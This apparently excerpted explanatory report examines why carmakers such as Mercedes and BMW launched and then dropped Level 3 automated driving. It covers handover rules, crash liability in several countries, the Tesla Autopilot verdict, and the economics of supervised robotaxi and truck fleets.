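A car approved under Regulation 157 differs most clearly from a Level 4 car when it has a severe failure. If an essential component such as a control unit breaks, the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet its requirements, but the car should still aim to hand control safely to the driver. A Level 4 car has to reach safety without the driver's help. For most other events, a car approved under Regulation 157 already does much of what Level 4 requires.

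Newer rules still allow systems that rely on a person to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the regulations separate systems that need a "fallback user" from systems that don't. A car with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A fixed time limit for taking over may therefore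 matter less in future than a manufacturer's evidence that its handovers work.

Stopping safely still leaves the passengers at the roadside or in a queue. Under proposed guidance on the new rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a car could hand control to its fallback user when someone such as a police officer is directing traffic. The car might be safe standing in front of the officer, but it would need the fallback user to drive past.

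## Which companies skipped or dropped Level 3, and why?

Regulation 157 gave carmakers a legal way to sell Level 3 cars, but few of them used it. Mercedes-Benz and BMW did, but both left the option out of their updated flagship saloons in 2026. Years earlier, Google had decided not to depend on a driver, after watching how its own staff behaved behind the wheel.

### Google's trial with its own employees

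In autumn 2012 Google's engineers thought their self-driving software was good enough to lend to colleagues outside the team. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a blog post from the driverless-taxi company that grew out of the project, gives that date, while Reuters has dated the filmed tests to 2013. The volunteers commuted in Lexus cars. They drove themselves until they had merged onto the motorway and settled into a single lane, then switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they must pay attention the whole time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera would film them.

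The volunteers all said the car made the commute less stressful and tiring. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family afterwards. But the volunteers didn't keep their promise to pay attention. At 65 mph, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Google spent some time on ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would make the whole trip without human intervention. According to the post, it did so because of the trial and studies in which some drivers were slow to take back control, and because such cars could carry people who can't drive.

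The trial, often cited as a reason to skip Level 3, is weak evidence of how well people respond when they are on call, because the volunteers were supposed to watch constantly. The post also doesn't give the number of volunteers or lapses, and Google published it three years after the trial to explain a strategy it had already chosen. The volunteers' behaviour is still striking because they knew they were being filmed, as did the safety driver in Tempe.

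Google could also skip Level 3 more easily than a carmaker could. It had no cars to sell, so it could spend years on research without losing sales, while a carmaker has to offer something in next year's model.

### Carmakers turn to Level 3

Audi planned to put the world's first Level 3 motorway system in its A8 luxury saloon in 2017. Hetzner (2021), in *Tired of traffic jams?*, reports that Audi dropped the plan in 2020 and then expected to offer automated driving in a new model in 2025. He says the industry's repeated delays happened because carmakers underestimated how hard it was to bring the technology safely to market, though Audi did not give this as a reason for dropping the A8 plan.

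In June 2021, BMW cited safety concerns when it indefinitely postponed the Level 3 feature it had promised for the iX, an electric SUV due that November. The concerns could have been about the handover to the driver or about the car's own driving.

Honda delivered a small run of Level 3 Legend saloons to customers in Japan, which Hetzner calls a rare exception. He writes that executives at other companies preferred supervised systems because they carried less legal risk. BMW also defended these systems on commercial grounds, writing in *automated driving can only serve one purpose*, on its press site, that Level 2 functions work almost everywhere and are already useful to customers.

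In 2022 two large carmakers, Ford and Mercedes, gave up on driverless taxis and chose systems between assisted and full autonomy. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed that autumn. Ford announced that it would concentrate on Level 2 and Level 3 systems instead, according to CleanTechnica's *Mercedes To Emphasize Efficiency & Range Over Robotaxis* (2022). Markus Schäfer, then chief technology officer of Mercedes, said in The Verge's *Mercedes-Benz won’t follow Tesla into the robotaxi game* (2022) that in 2016 or 2017 the company had expected to solve the robotaxi problem quickly. It dropped robotaxis because developing them alongside a system for private cars proved too expensive.

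Two of these companies moved into the middle for financial reasons, because full autonomy was taking longer and costing more than they had planned. This conflicts with the commercial version of the unstable-middle claim, which is that financial pressure should push companies out of the middle. Neither decision shows that the middle was profitable, but the companies could at least sell something while they waited for full autonomy.

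### What a Level 3 buyer got

Mercedes was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for a Level 3 system, in December 2021, and began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It offered Drive Pilot on the S-Class, its flagship saloon, and on the electric EQS. Chief executive Ola Källenius had said at an industry event the year before that customers would win back time.

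Drivers could use the launch version of Mercedes' Level 3 system only in traffic jams. According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, it worked only in daylight, at up to 60 km/h, behind another vehicle, and on motorways with separated carriageways that Mercedes had already mapped. It switched itself off in bad weather. Popular Science's *This new Mercedes self-driving system* explains that a sensor in the front wheel arch detected when the road was too wet from the water thrown up by the tyre.

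A commuter near Stuttgart might therefore have gone a whole December day without using the system. It would be dark during the morning and evening queues. At midday the road might be light and dry, but traffic would be moving too fast, at 110 km/h.

| | On sale from | Top speed | Roads | Light, weather and traffic | Price | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany, first version | May 2022 | 60 km/h | Mapped motorways | Daylight, no bad weather, a vehicle ahead | €5,000–7,000 for three years | Replaced by the faster version |
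| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany, faster version | Early 2025 | 95 km/h | Whole motorway network, over 13,000 km | Flowing traffic, under set conditions | Free update for existing cars | January 2026 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Approved motorways in California and Nevada | Daylight, clear weather, moderate to heavy traffic | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware | January 2026 |
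| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | March 2024 | 60 km/h | Motorways with separated carriageways | Good weather | €6,000 | April 2026 |

*Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S.* (Jones, 2024) gives the Mercedes subscription prices, and *Mercedes Is A Leader In Autonomy. You Just Haven't Seen It Yet* (George, 2024) gives the American operating conditions. "Dropped" means the carmaker left the system out of the updated S-Class or 7 Series. Over 250 working days, an American subscriber paid $10 a day, including days when the road was clear or it rained.

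Schäfer told Popular Science that once the system worked at 40 mph, going faster was "pure mathematics" and sensor technology. Mercedes took more than two years to raise the German limit to 95 km/h. Ekovitrin's *Mercedes-Benz Almanya'da 95 km/s Seviye 3 otonom sürüş için onay aldı*, a Turkish report on the approval in December 2024, says that owners could install the faster version over the internet, with no change to the car. Mercedes was then aiming for 130 km/h by the end of 2030. Until the system reached that speed, a driver who wanted to read on an open motorway had to travel well below normal cruising speed.

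### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, dropped Level 3 before selling a system. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company had shelved its Level 3 system, AutoDrive. A later Reuters article, carried by TimesLIVE in February 2026, lists the reasons as high costs, technological challenges and concerns about demand.

The updated S-Class appeared without Drive Pilot in January 2026, and Mercedes then left it out of the updated EQS as well. *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, an article on the Czech site Auto.cz, reports that Mercedes blamed lukewarm demand and high production costs. Its representatives told WardsAuto, an American trade publication, that another reason in the United States was the need to get a Level 3 system certified state by state.

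TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* mentions that Luminar, which made Drive Pilot's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), later declared bankruptcy. That may also have made the system harder to keep in production, but Mercedes did not give Auto.cz or WardsAuto that reason.

BMW dropped Level 3 within weeks of Mercedes. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a company spokesperson told the German trade paper Automobilwoche that the reasons were limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. A statement quoted in Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* adds that the costs of the system, of validating it and of monitoring regulations "remain very high". electrive's own assessment, in *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, is that the car needed expensive lidar for a feature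 that didn't work at normal motorway speeds.

Both companies replaced Level 3 with cheaper supervised systems that work in more places. BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and changes lanes when they confirm with a glance at the mirror. In the iX3, a new electric SUV, it is part of a €1,450 package that also includes stopping at red lights. The package costs about a quarter as much as Personal Pilot L3, and Motorway Assistant's top speed is more than twice as high. Electrive expected a similar price in the 7 Series.

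Mercedes now sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers through junctions and city traffic as well as on motorways. ArenaEV, an electric-car news site, reports a US price of $3,950 for three years in the CLA, a smaller saloon. Three years of Drive Pilot cost $7,500, plus a separate charge for the hardware.

Much of the saving comes from parts that a supervised car can do without. Drive Pilot had duplicate power, steering and braking systems and more than 35 sensors. According to Auto.cz, the new system uses 27 sensors, all cameras, radars or ultrasonic detectors, but WardsAuto says it also includes lidar. WardsAuto also says Mercedes would mainly have to put back the duplicate steering, braking and power systems to reach Level 3.

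The customer gives up the freedom to look away. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech* (November 2026) describes a 45-minute drive around San Francisco with a company engineer beside him. The car dealt with a double-parked lorry and a scooter rider who darted out in front of it, but he had to take over at roadworks by a junction. He also nudged the wheel once because the car was closer to the oncoming lane than he liked. He enjoyed the experience and described his job as monitoring, which Google's volunteers did badly.

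### Has Mercedes given up on Level 3?

For most of 2026, Mercedes described the withdrawal as a pause. At the start of the year, it said it was working on a new version for speeds up to 130 km/h. In June, Georges Massing, its head of driver-assistance development, told Dickmann (2026), an adviser to the trade publication Driving Vision News, that "we are not giving up on Level 3". He said customers had liked the system but wanted it to do more. The new version would work more often and in more kinds of weather, and would arrive "in the next few years". In October, according to Auto.cz, chief technology officer Jörg Burzer appeared with an executive from NVIDIA, the company's chip and software partner, and said this version could come in the next few years.

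Then in November several outlets reported that Mercedes would skip Level 3, based on remarks Burzer had made at a press event attended by the American magazine Road & Track. Perez wrote in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company planned to improve its Level 2 system and eventually "skip Level 3 altogether", with Level 4 reaching its production cars some time after 2030.

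The words about skipping are Perez's summary. He quotes a much milder remark from Burzer, who said that "sometimes if you are too early", you find that you have to work on what the customer really wants. Others exaggerated the story as they repeated it. Bierenkoven wrote that Mercedes had, in its own words, come to "regret" rushing Level 3, and linked to Perez's article, which doesn't contain that word. ifeng's Chinese version, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), claims in its headline that the pioneer of Level 3 had sentenced it to death.

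Auto.cz compared Burzer's remarks with the company's earlier statements and concluded that Mercedes had changed its priorities without giving up on Level 3. That is the more careful reading, since Burzer had discussed a faster version only a month before. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade article from 12 November, likewise says that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 "vorerst" (for now). But Mercedes has not announced a launch date, and it could let a plan that stays "a few years" away lapse without ever cancelling it.

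The two plans may also be less opposed than they seem from the headlines. If Mercedes develops backup steering, braking and power for Level 4, it could offer Level 3 on the same hardware at little extra cost. It is already testing a Level 4 robotaxi based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi, four years after Schäfer called robotaxis too expensive. Massing told Dickmann that data from such projects would help Mercedes develop a private Level 4 car, its main goal.

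### Who still plans to sell Level 3?

Ford intends to introduce a Level 3 system on affordable electric models from 2028. Doug Field, then its head of electric vehicles, digital and design, told Reuters that the company could start saving drivers time immediately, and cheaply. General Motors is also aiming for 2028, and Honda has announced a Level 3 plan. In December 2025 the Chinese government approved a car with Level 3 capability for the first time. The permit is an early step and doesn't show that Chinese drivers will pay for the feature.

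Audi, BMW and Stellantis all announced Level 3 systems that they later postponed or shelved, so announcements are weak evidence in this industry. But Ford's plan would test whether people want Level 3 in a cheaper car. Mercedes and BMW sold it as an expensive option on expensive saloons, so few people could have bought it even if it had worked everywhere. If Ford follows through and buyers still refuse it, the case against Level 3 will be much stronger.

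Competition from China gives carmakers a reason to keep pursuing Level 3. TimesLIVE reports that Leapmotor and BYD include advanced supervised driving in the price of the car. If buyers elsewhere come to expect the same, other companies will find it harder to charge for Level 2, and letting drivers look away may be one of the few extras they can still sell. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with General Motors, thinks the only reasons for a carmaker to offer autonomy are to hold off Waymo or to charge more.

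Some people in the wider industry doubt that Level 3 will pay. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the car-parts supplier Bosch, told Reuters that nobody knows whether Level 3 "ever makes financial sense". John Krafcik said that carmakers and customers who had tried it were finding it wasn't worth the effort. Krafcik is experienced but not neutral. He used to run Waymo and now sits on the board of Rivian, an electric-car maker that sells hands-free Level 2 driving.

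Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, objects to the design of Level 3 because the car has to travel the length of several football fields while it waits for the driver. He thinks it makes more sense to allow Level 4 under a wide enough set of conditions to be useful.

### Did failed handovers cause the withdrawals?

Mercedes and BMW both cited weak demand and high costs, and Mercedes also cited American regulation. Neither blamed drivers who failed to take over. BMW's 2021 delay comes closest to a safety explanation, but BMW launched Level 3 three years later. By the companies' own accounts, the early Level 3 products support the claim that the middle is commercially unstable, but offer little evidence that it is unstable for safety reasons.

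A company has little reason to publicize a safety problem with a product it has just sold, so its silence doesn't prove that the handovers worked. A clean crash record wouldn't prove much either, because few people bought these systems and they could use them mainly in slow daytime traffic, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. The record might be quite different at 130 km/h in the rain.

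Safety concerns also helped make Drive Pilot unattractive. According to SlashGear, 60 km/h was the highest speed the rules then allowed for such a car. Low speed, dry roads and a vehicle ahead make driving easier for the car and give a slow driver more time to take over, but they also exclude most of the journeys on which people would like to read. To widen the conditions, a carmaker has to build a car that can handle more problems alone, which costs more. So customers may have rejected Drive Pilot because it worked in too few conditions, and those conditions were limited partly because nobody could count on the driver to respond in time.

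If so, a wider operational design domain should bring the customers back, as Mercedes hopes. The only attempt so far is not encouraging, since Mercedes raised the system's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h in early 2025 and dropped it from the S-Class about a year later. But a year is a short trial for an option on an expensive saloon near the end of its model cycle, and 95 km/h is still too slow for most motorway driving. A version that worked at 130 km/h in ordinary weather would be a fairer test, but nobody has sold one yet.

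The withdrawals also fit poorly with the idea that the whole middle is unstable. When Google lost confidence in human supervision, it moved to cars that need no driver. Mercedes and BMW instead moved to cars that require the constant attention Google's volunteers had promised but failed to give. According to *Mercedes-Benz will freihändiges Fahren bei Tempo 130 ermöglichen*, a November 2026 Reuters report on cash.ch, Mercedes wants its German customers to be able to drive hands-free at 130 km/h by the end of the year. Mercedes had promised the same speed for Level 3, but drivers will now have to watch the road.

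## Who is liable when the human is only partly in charge?

When BMW and Mercedes-Benz replaced Level 3 with supervised driving, they made their customers responsible for the driving again. If the legal version of the unstable-middle claim is right, we would expect companies to move away from products that leave it unclear who was driving, as these two did.

Liability after a crash can mean a careless driving charge, a claim for compensation by the injured, or a lawsuit against the manufacturer for selling a defective car. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the driving, but the injured can still sue the manufacturer over a defect. At Level 3 the law may excuse the driver while the system drives, to an extent that varies by country. S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 is therefore too broad. TimesLIVE cites an American law journal article that calls the question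 "murky".

### Germany, Britain and Florida

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 so that drivers may turn their attention away from traffic while a Level 3 system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to or when the system obviously can no longer handle the driving. They are still legally the driver. Injured people can get compensation without proving who was driving, because the vehicle's registered keeper is liable regardless of fault and must carry insurance. The driver is also liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. The manufacturer usually pays only if someone then proves a defect.

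The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* counts a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention", which excludes Level 2. A company must be responsible for keeping each authorised car up to that standard. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

The Act calls the person on call the "user-in-charge". Its second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives. They can still be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed, failing to pay a toll, or walking away from a badly parked car. A separate law from 2018 covers compensation. Under that law, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

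Florida's traffic code treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator once someone has switched it on, even with a person in the driver's seat. Like the British immunity, this rule applies to traffic offences. Ordinary negligence and product-liability law still determine who compensates the injured.

Carmakers' promises can also be narrower than they sound. Motoring journalists reported that Mercedes would accept legal liability for crashes with Drive Pilot switched on. Koopman objected that the company was offering only to answer for defects in its product, which the law already required. An American owner might still be blamed first and need years of expert engineering work to prove a defect.

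### Six seconds after the takeover request

All of these laws are hardest to apply when a crash happens during the handover. Suppose a Level 3 car in Britain approaches roadworks and gives its user ten seconds to take over, but six seconds later it hits a cone and then a worker.

If the user hasn't touched the controls, the immunity still applies until the ten seconds are up. If the user has started steering, they are driving again. The Act still protects them if the crash resulted from something the car did earlier and they drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

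If the crash happens after 12 seconds, with the user still watching a film, the immunity has normally ended. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, gives the end of the request as a prime example of when the user becomes liable. But the car must be able to deal safely with a user who never responds, and if the crash happened because the car failed to do so, the user is still immune.

The user has to prove that the system was driving and that the time hadn't run out, so the car's records would matter a great deal. To rely on the exception, the user needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception doesn't apply.

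This is close to a rule that assigns each moment of a trip to one party, which would count against the legal version of the claim. But a court would still have to decide what to expect of a careful driver who looked up from a film four seconds earlier, given that hurried drivers in simulator studies often brake and steer badly. The rule is also untested, because these provisions did not come into force when the Act became law in May 2024.

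### Two routes to approval

In Europe and many other places, a carmaker needs approval for a new type of vehicle before selling it. United Nations regulations let one country's authority test the vehicle and other countries recognise the result. Level 3 motorway systems get approval under Regulation 157, while Level 2 systems can use Regulation 171.

| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
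|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2021 | September 2024 |
| Who drives | System, while active | Driver, with the system's help |
| Top speed | 60 km/h at first, 130 km/h since January 2023 | Depends on the system's design |
| Roads | Roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists | Motorways and other roads |
| National traffic rules | System must follow them | Driver makes up for what the system can't follow |
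| Parties applying it | 57 | 61 |

Regulations 157 and 171 have similar numbers of parties, so those numbers do not explain the difference in reach. A United Nations (2020) treaty record, since updated, lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, including the European Union. The United Nations' *Règlement de l'ONU n° 171* (2024) lists 59 parties to Regulation 171, and GlobalAutoRegs lists 61 at a later vote.

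Approval under Regulation 157 covers the car but leaves national rules on driver behaviour untouched, so each country must decide whether a person behind the wheel may look away from the road, for example to read. According to S&P Global, only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have changed their laws to allow Level 3. The car must also obey the traffic rules wherever it drives. *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that the manufacturer must name the countries it is applying for and make the system comply with their rules.

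*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) says that a supervised system may not be able to follow every traffic rule because the rules vary so much between countries, but that the driver's "continued involvement" compensates for this. It also says that responsibility never transfers from the driver, even when the car starts a manoeuvre itself. A maker of Level 2 systems can therefore sell them in countries that have never changed their laws on who is driving.

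Regulators are trying to make Level 3 easier to use across borders, though this may add paperwork. In April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) listed a proposal to give authorities in other countries 30 days' notice before an approval that affects them. In September, a United Nations working party supported clearer rules for systems that can operate in several territories. A vote is due in March 2027.

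Ambitious supervised systems can face national barriers too. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for more than a year and a half before approving it. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that the approval was initially valid only in that country because it relied on an exception for technology that common European rules don't yet cover. Just Auto reports that BMW and Ford already had approvals for assistance systems, but that their scope varied between EU countries.

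Regulation 171 is also expanding to cover more of what such systems do. When the working party discussed wider rules for hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car, Norway's representative said the rules might bring assistance too close to automated driving. A United Nations committee adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). If supervised cars keep taking on more of the driving, regulators will find it harder to justify treating them as ordinary assistance.

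### What a jury made of Autopilot

A driver's responsibility doesn't protect the carmaker from every claim. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

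In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver.

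The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three safeguards Tesla could have added: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, camera checks that drivers were watching, and braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Florida courts can judge a design by whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Marketing is important under the first test, and the plaintiffs say Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

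Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the missing safeguards were not standard in the industry. They add that a system that braked for hazards outside the lane could also have braked for no reason and caused a rear-end collision. Their best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

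The argument about industry standards is weaker. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera facing the driver and a restriction to mapped motorways. A carmaker could therefore build both safeguards in 2019, though that doesn't prove that either would have saved Benavides.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's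 latest request to the court.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in the case and that dozens of similar cases are pending. In September 2025, the month after the verdict, Tesla confidentially settled two California lawsuits over Autopilot crashes. One large award and some private settlements aren't enough to estimate what a Level 2 system costs its maker in court.

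### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", which Koopman applies to supervised driving. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people often blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the machine. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the startled pilots to fly the plane.

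Supervised driving fits this description closely. Regulation 171 acknowledges both driver complacency and the limits of driver monitoring. It requires warnings and, if the driver ignores them, an automatic stop, but it leaves responsibility with the driver. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver and decided not to charge Uber.

One objection is that some drivers have plenty of control and choose not to use it. McGee could have left his phone on the floor or taken his foot off the accelerator. If courts treated every inattentive driver as a victim of bad design, drivers would have less reason to pay attention. Elish is concerned with misplaced blame, so she doesn't have to excuse every driver, but a court can't use her idea to determine how much control a particular driver had.

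The jury in Miami dealt with this by dividing the fault, assigning 67% to the driver. Civil courts can do that, and it gives both the driver and the maker a reason to be careful. But a criminal court can't convict a driver of part of an offence. The British immunity addresses the problem for people who must be ready to take over at Level 3, but it doesn't cover a Level 2 driver who makes the same mistake.

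### Why makers still prefer supervised driving

The *Benavides* verdict means supervised driving protects carmakers from liability less than they may have hoped, but it probably doesn't make Level 3 more attractive. According to a McKinsey survey reported by TimesLIVE, developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that can also handle city streets. On those figures, the difference is about $750 million, roughly three times the award against Tesla. A company that spent the extra money could still be sued over its Level 3 cars, and it would have a weaker argument that the driver should have been watching.

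The verdict is also more likely to change supervised cars than to remove them from sale. All three safeguards the plaintiffs wanted would have left Autopilot a Level 2 system. The business groups predict that carmakers will drop useful features to avoid such awards. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both sides have an interest in the outcome. So far, carmakers have not abandoned supervised driving, and Mercedes and BMW switched to it after the verdict.

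Liability therefore makes Level 3 harder to sell, mostly because each country has to decide what the person behind the wheel may do, and the British Act suggests that lawmakers can settle much of that. But it gives makers a reason to stay at Level 2, where the driver still takes most of the blame. That advantage would shrink if more juries followed the one in Miami, or if regulators began to treat the most capable supervised cars as automated.

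## How much is autonomy worth if a human must still supervise it?

A taxi company that replaces its drivers with supervisors still has to pay the supervisors, while private owners supervise their own cars for free. The commercial version of the unstable-middle claim therefore needs to be tested separately for fleets and private cars.

### What a fleet saves on drivers

An ordinary taxi needs one hour of a driver's work for every hour on the road. If one person supervises N vehicles, each vehicle needs only 1/N of an hour. Assuming supervisors and drivers earn the same, the company saves this share of its driver labour:

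*Share saved = 1 − 1/N*

A company that runs robotaxis with safety drivers, or self-driving trucks with observers in the cab, saves nothing because it still pays one person per vehicle.

To turn these shares into money, we need to know what drivers cost. *Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis* (Nunes, Huh and colleagues, 2021) modelled one market and put the price of a conventional taxi at $3.55 a mile. The driver accounts for over half the cost of a standard taxi, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars. If that share applies to the $3.55 price, the driver costs more than about $1.78 a mile.

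American trucking companies spent an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, according to ATRI (2026), an industry research institute. Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) reports that drivers' wages and benefits made up $1.028 of that, or 44%.

| Vehicles per supervisor | Driver labour saved | Saving per taxi mile | Saving per truck mile |
|---|---|---|---|
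| 1 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 50% | $0.89 | $0.51 |
| 3 | 67% | $1.18 | $0.69 |
| 20 | 95% | $1.69 | $0.98 |
| 40 | 97.5% | $1.73 | $1.00 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few vehicles added per supervisor. Going from one taxi per supervisor to three saves $1.18 a mile, while going from 20 to 40 saves four cents.

The savings also limit what a company can afford to spend on automation. With three taxis per supervisor, the sensors, computers and everything else that automation requires must cost less than $1.18 a mile to be cheaper than using drivers. With one supervisor per taxi, any extra cost is a loss. Companies accept that loss during testing because they expect to remove the supervisor later.

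### What the formula leaves out

In 2019 General Motors put the cost of ride-hailing at about $3 a mile and expected it to fall to about $1 without a driver, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). The researchers Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez objected that taxis are in use only about half the time and that a robotaxi company would still have to pay remote staff.

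The 2021 model by Nunes and colleagues includes both costs and a profit for the operator. It puts the fare for a driverless taxi between $1.42 and $2.24 a mile, depending on how mature the technology is. The 82-cent difference comes entirely from how much human oversight the cars need. Once oversight is light, using each taxi more lowers the fare much more than cutting oversight further. In the most mature version, a 5% rise in the use of each taxi lowers the fare by 4.8%, while a 5% cut in oversight costs lowers it by 0.6%. Without idle time and profit, the fare could drop to 47 cents, which helps explain why early forecasts were so optimistic.

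Real driverless taxis have cost far more than those in the model. McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car?* estimates a cost of $8.20 a mile in 2024 for a fleet of 1,000 in a typical American city. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy BCG, puts the initial cost at $5 to $10 a kilometre, or roughly $8 to $16 a mile. The IEA reports that robotaxi rides are still more expensive than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed.

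Little of this comes from the price of the cars. Waymo's first commercial robotaxi, a Jaguar with 40 sensors, cost more than $100,000, and the IEA says the company has since cut that to around $70,000. Waymo's 3,000 cars drive over four million miles a week, so each averages about 69,000 miles a year. A $70,000 car that lasted five years at that rate would cost about 20 cents a mile before interest.

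Much of the rest is the cost of running a small fleet. A company has to map a city, adapt its software and set up charging and service depots before it earns a fare. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that entering a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million, and that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably across 10 to 15 cities, to break even on its operations. It also needs passengers, and in BCG's survey of more than 9,000 people, only 30% to 35% of Americans and Europeans were willing to use a robotaxi today.

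Both consultancies expect costs to fall to about $1.30 a mile by 2035, which would make driverless taxis much cheaper than taxis with drivers. But these forecasts are for fleets several times larger than Waymo's, so the financial incentive for full autonomy still depends largely on fleets growing that large.

### The same sum for trucks

Removing the driver still leaves more than half the cost of running a truck. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) puts the truck and trailer at 40 cents a mile, repairs at 22 cents, insurance at 11 cents and tyres at 5 cents. Fuel adds about 48 cents.

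Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that automation adds $125,000 to $150,000 to the price of a tractor unit that costs about $200,000. Over five years at the industry's average of about 86,000 miles a year, that comes to 29 to 35 cents a mile. Using one supervisor for every two trucks would save enough to cover that cost, but keeping an observer in every cab would save nothing.

A truck without anyone on board can drive all night, while a human driver must rest after 11 hours at the wheel. This lets the owner spread the cost of the truck over more miles, but somebody still has to load and unload it.

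Driverless trucks, like driverless taxis, currently cost much more than this sum implies. Goldman Sachs researchers put the cost at around $8.60 a mile today, according to Axios. They expect driverless trucks to become cheaper than human-driven ones in 2028 and to cost perhaps $2 a mile by 2035. Bot Auto, a self-driving truck company, says it has already reached $1.89 a mile on a 230-mile route between Houston and Dallas. This is weak evidence of what a whole fleet would cost, because it covers a single route where the company had delivered its first load without a safety driver only the week before.

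### Why advising a car costs less than watching it

A company can reach 20 vehicles per supervisor only if it stops asking people to watch the vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That is about 43 cars per agent, but some of those cars are parked or charging.

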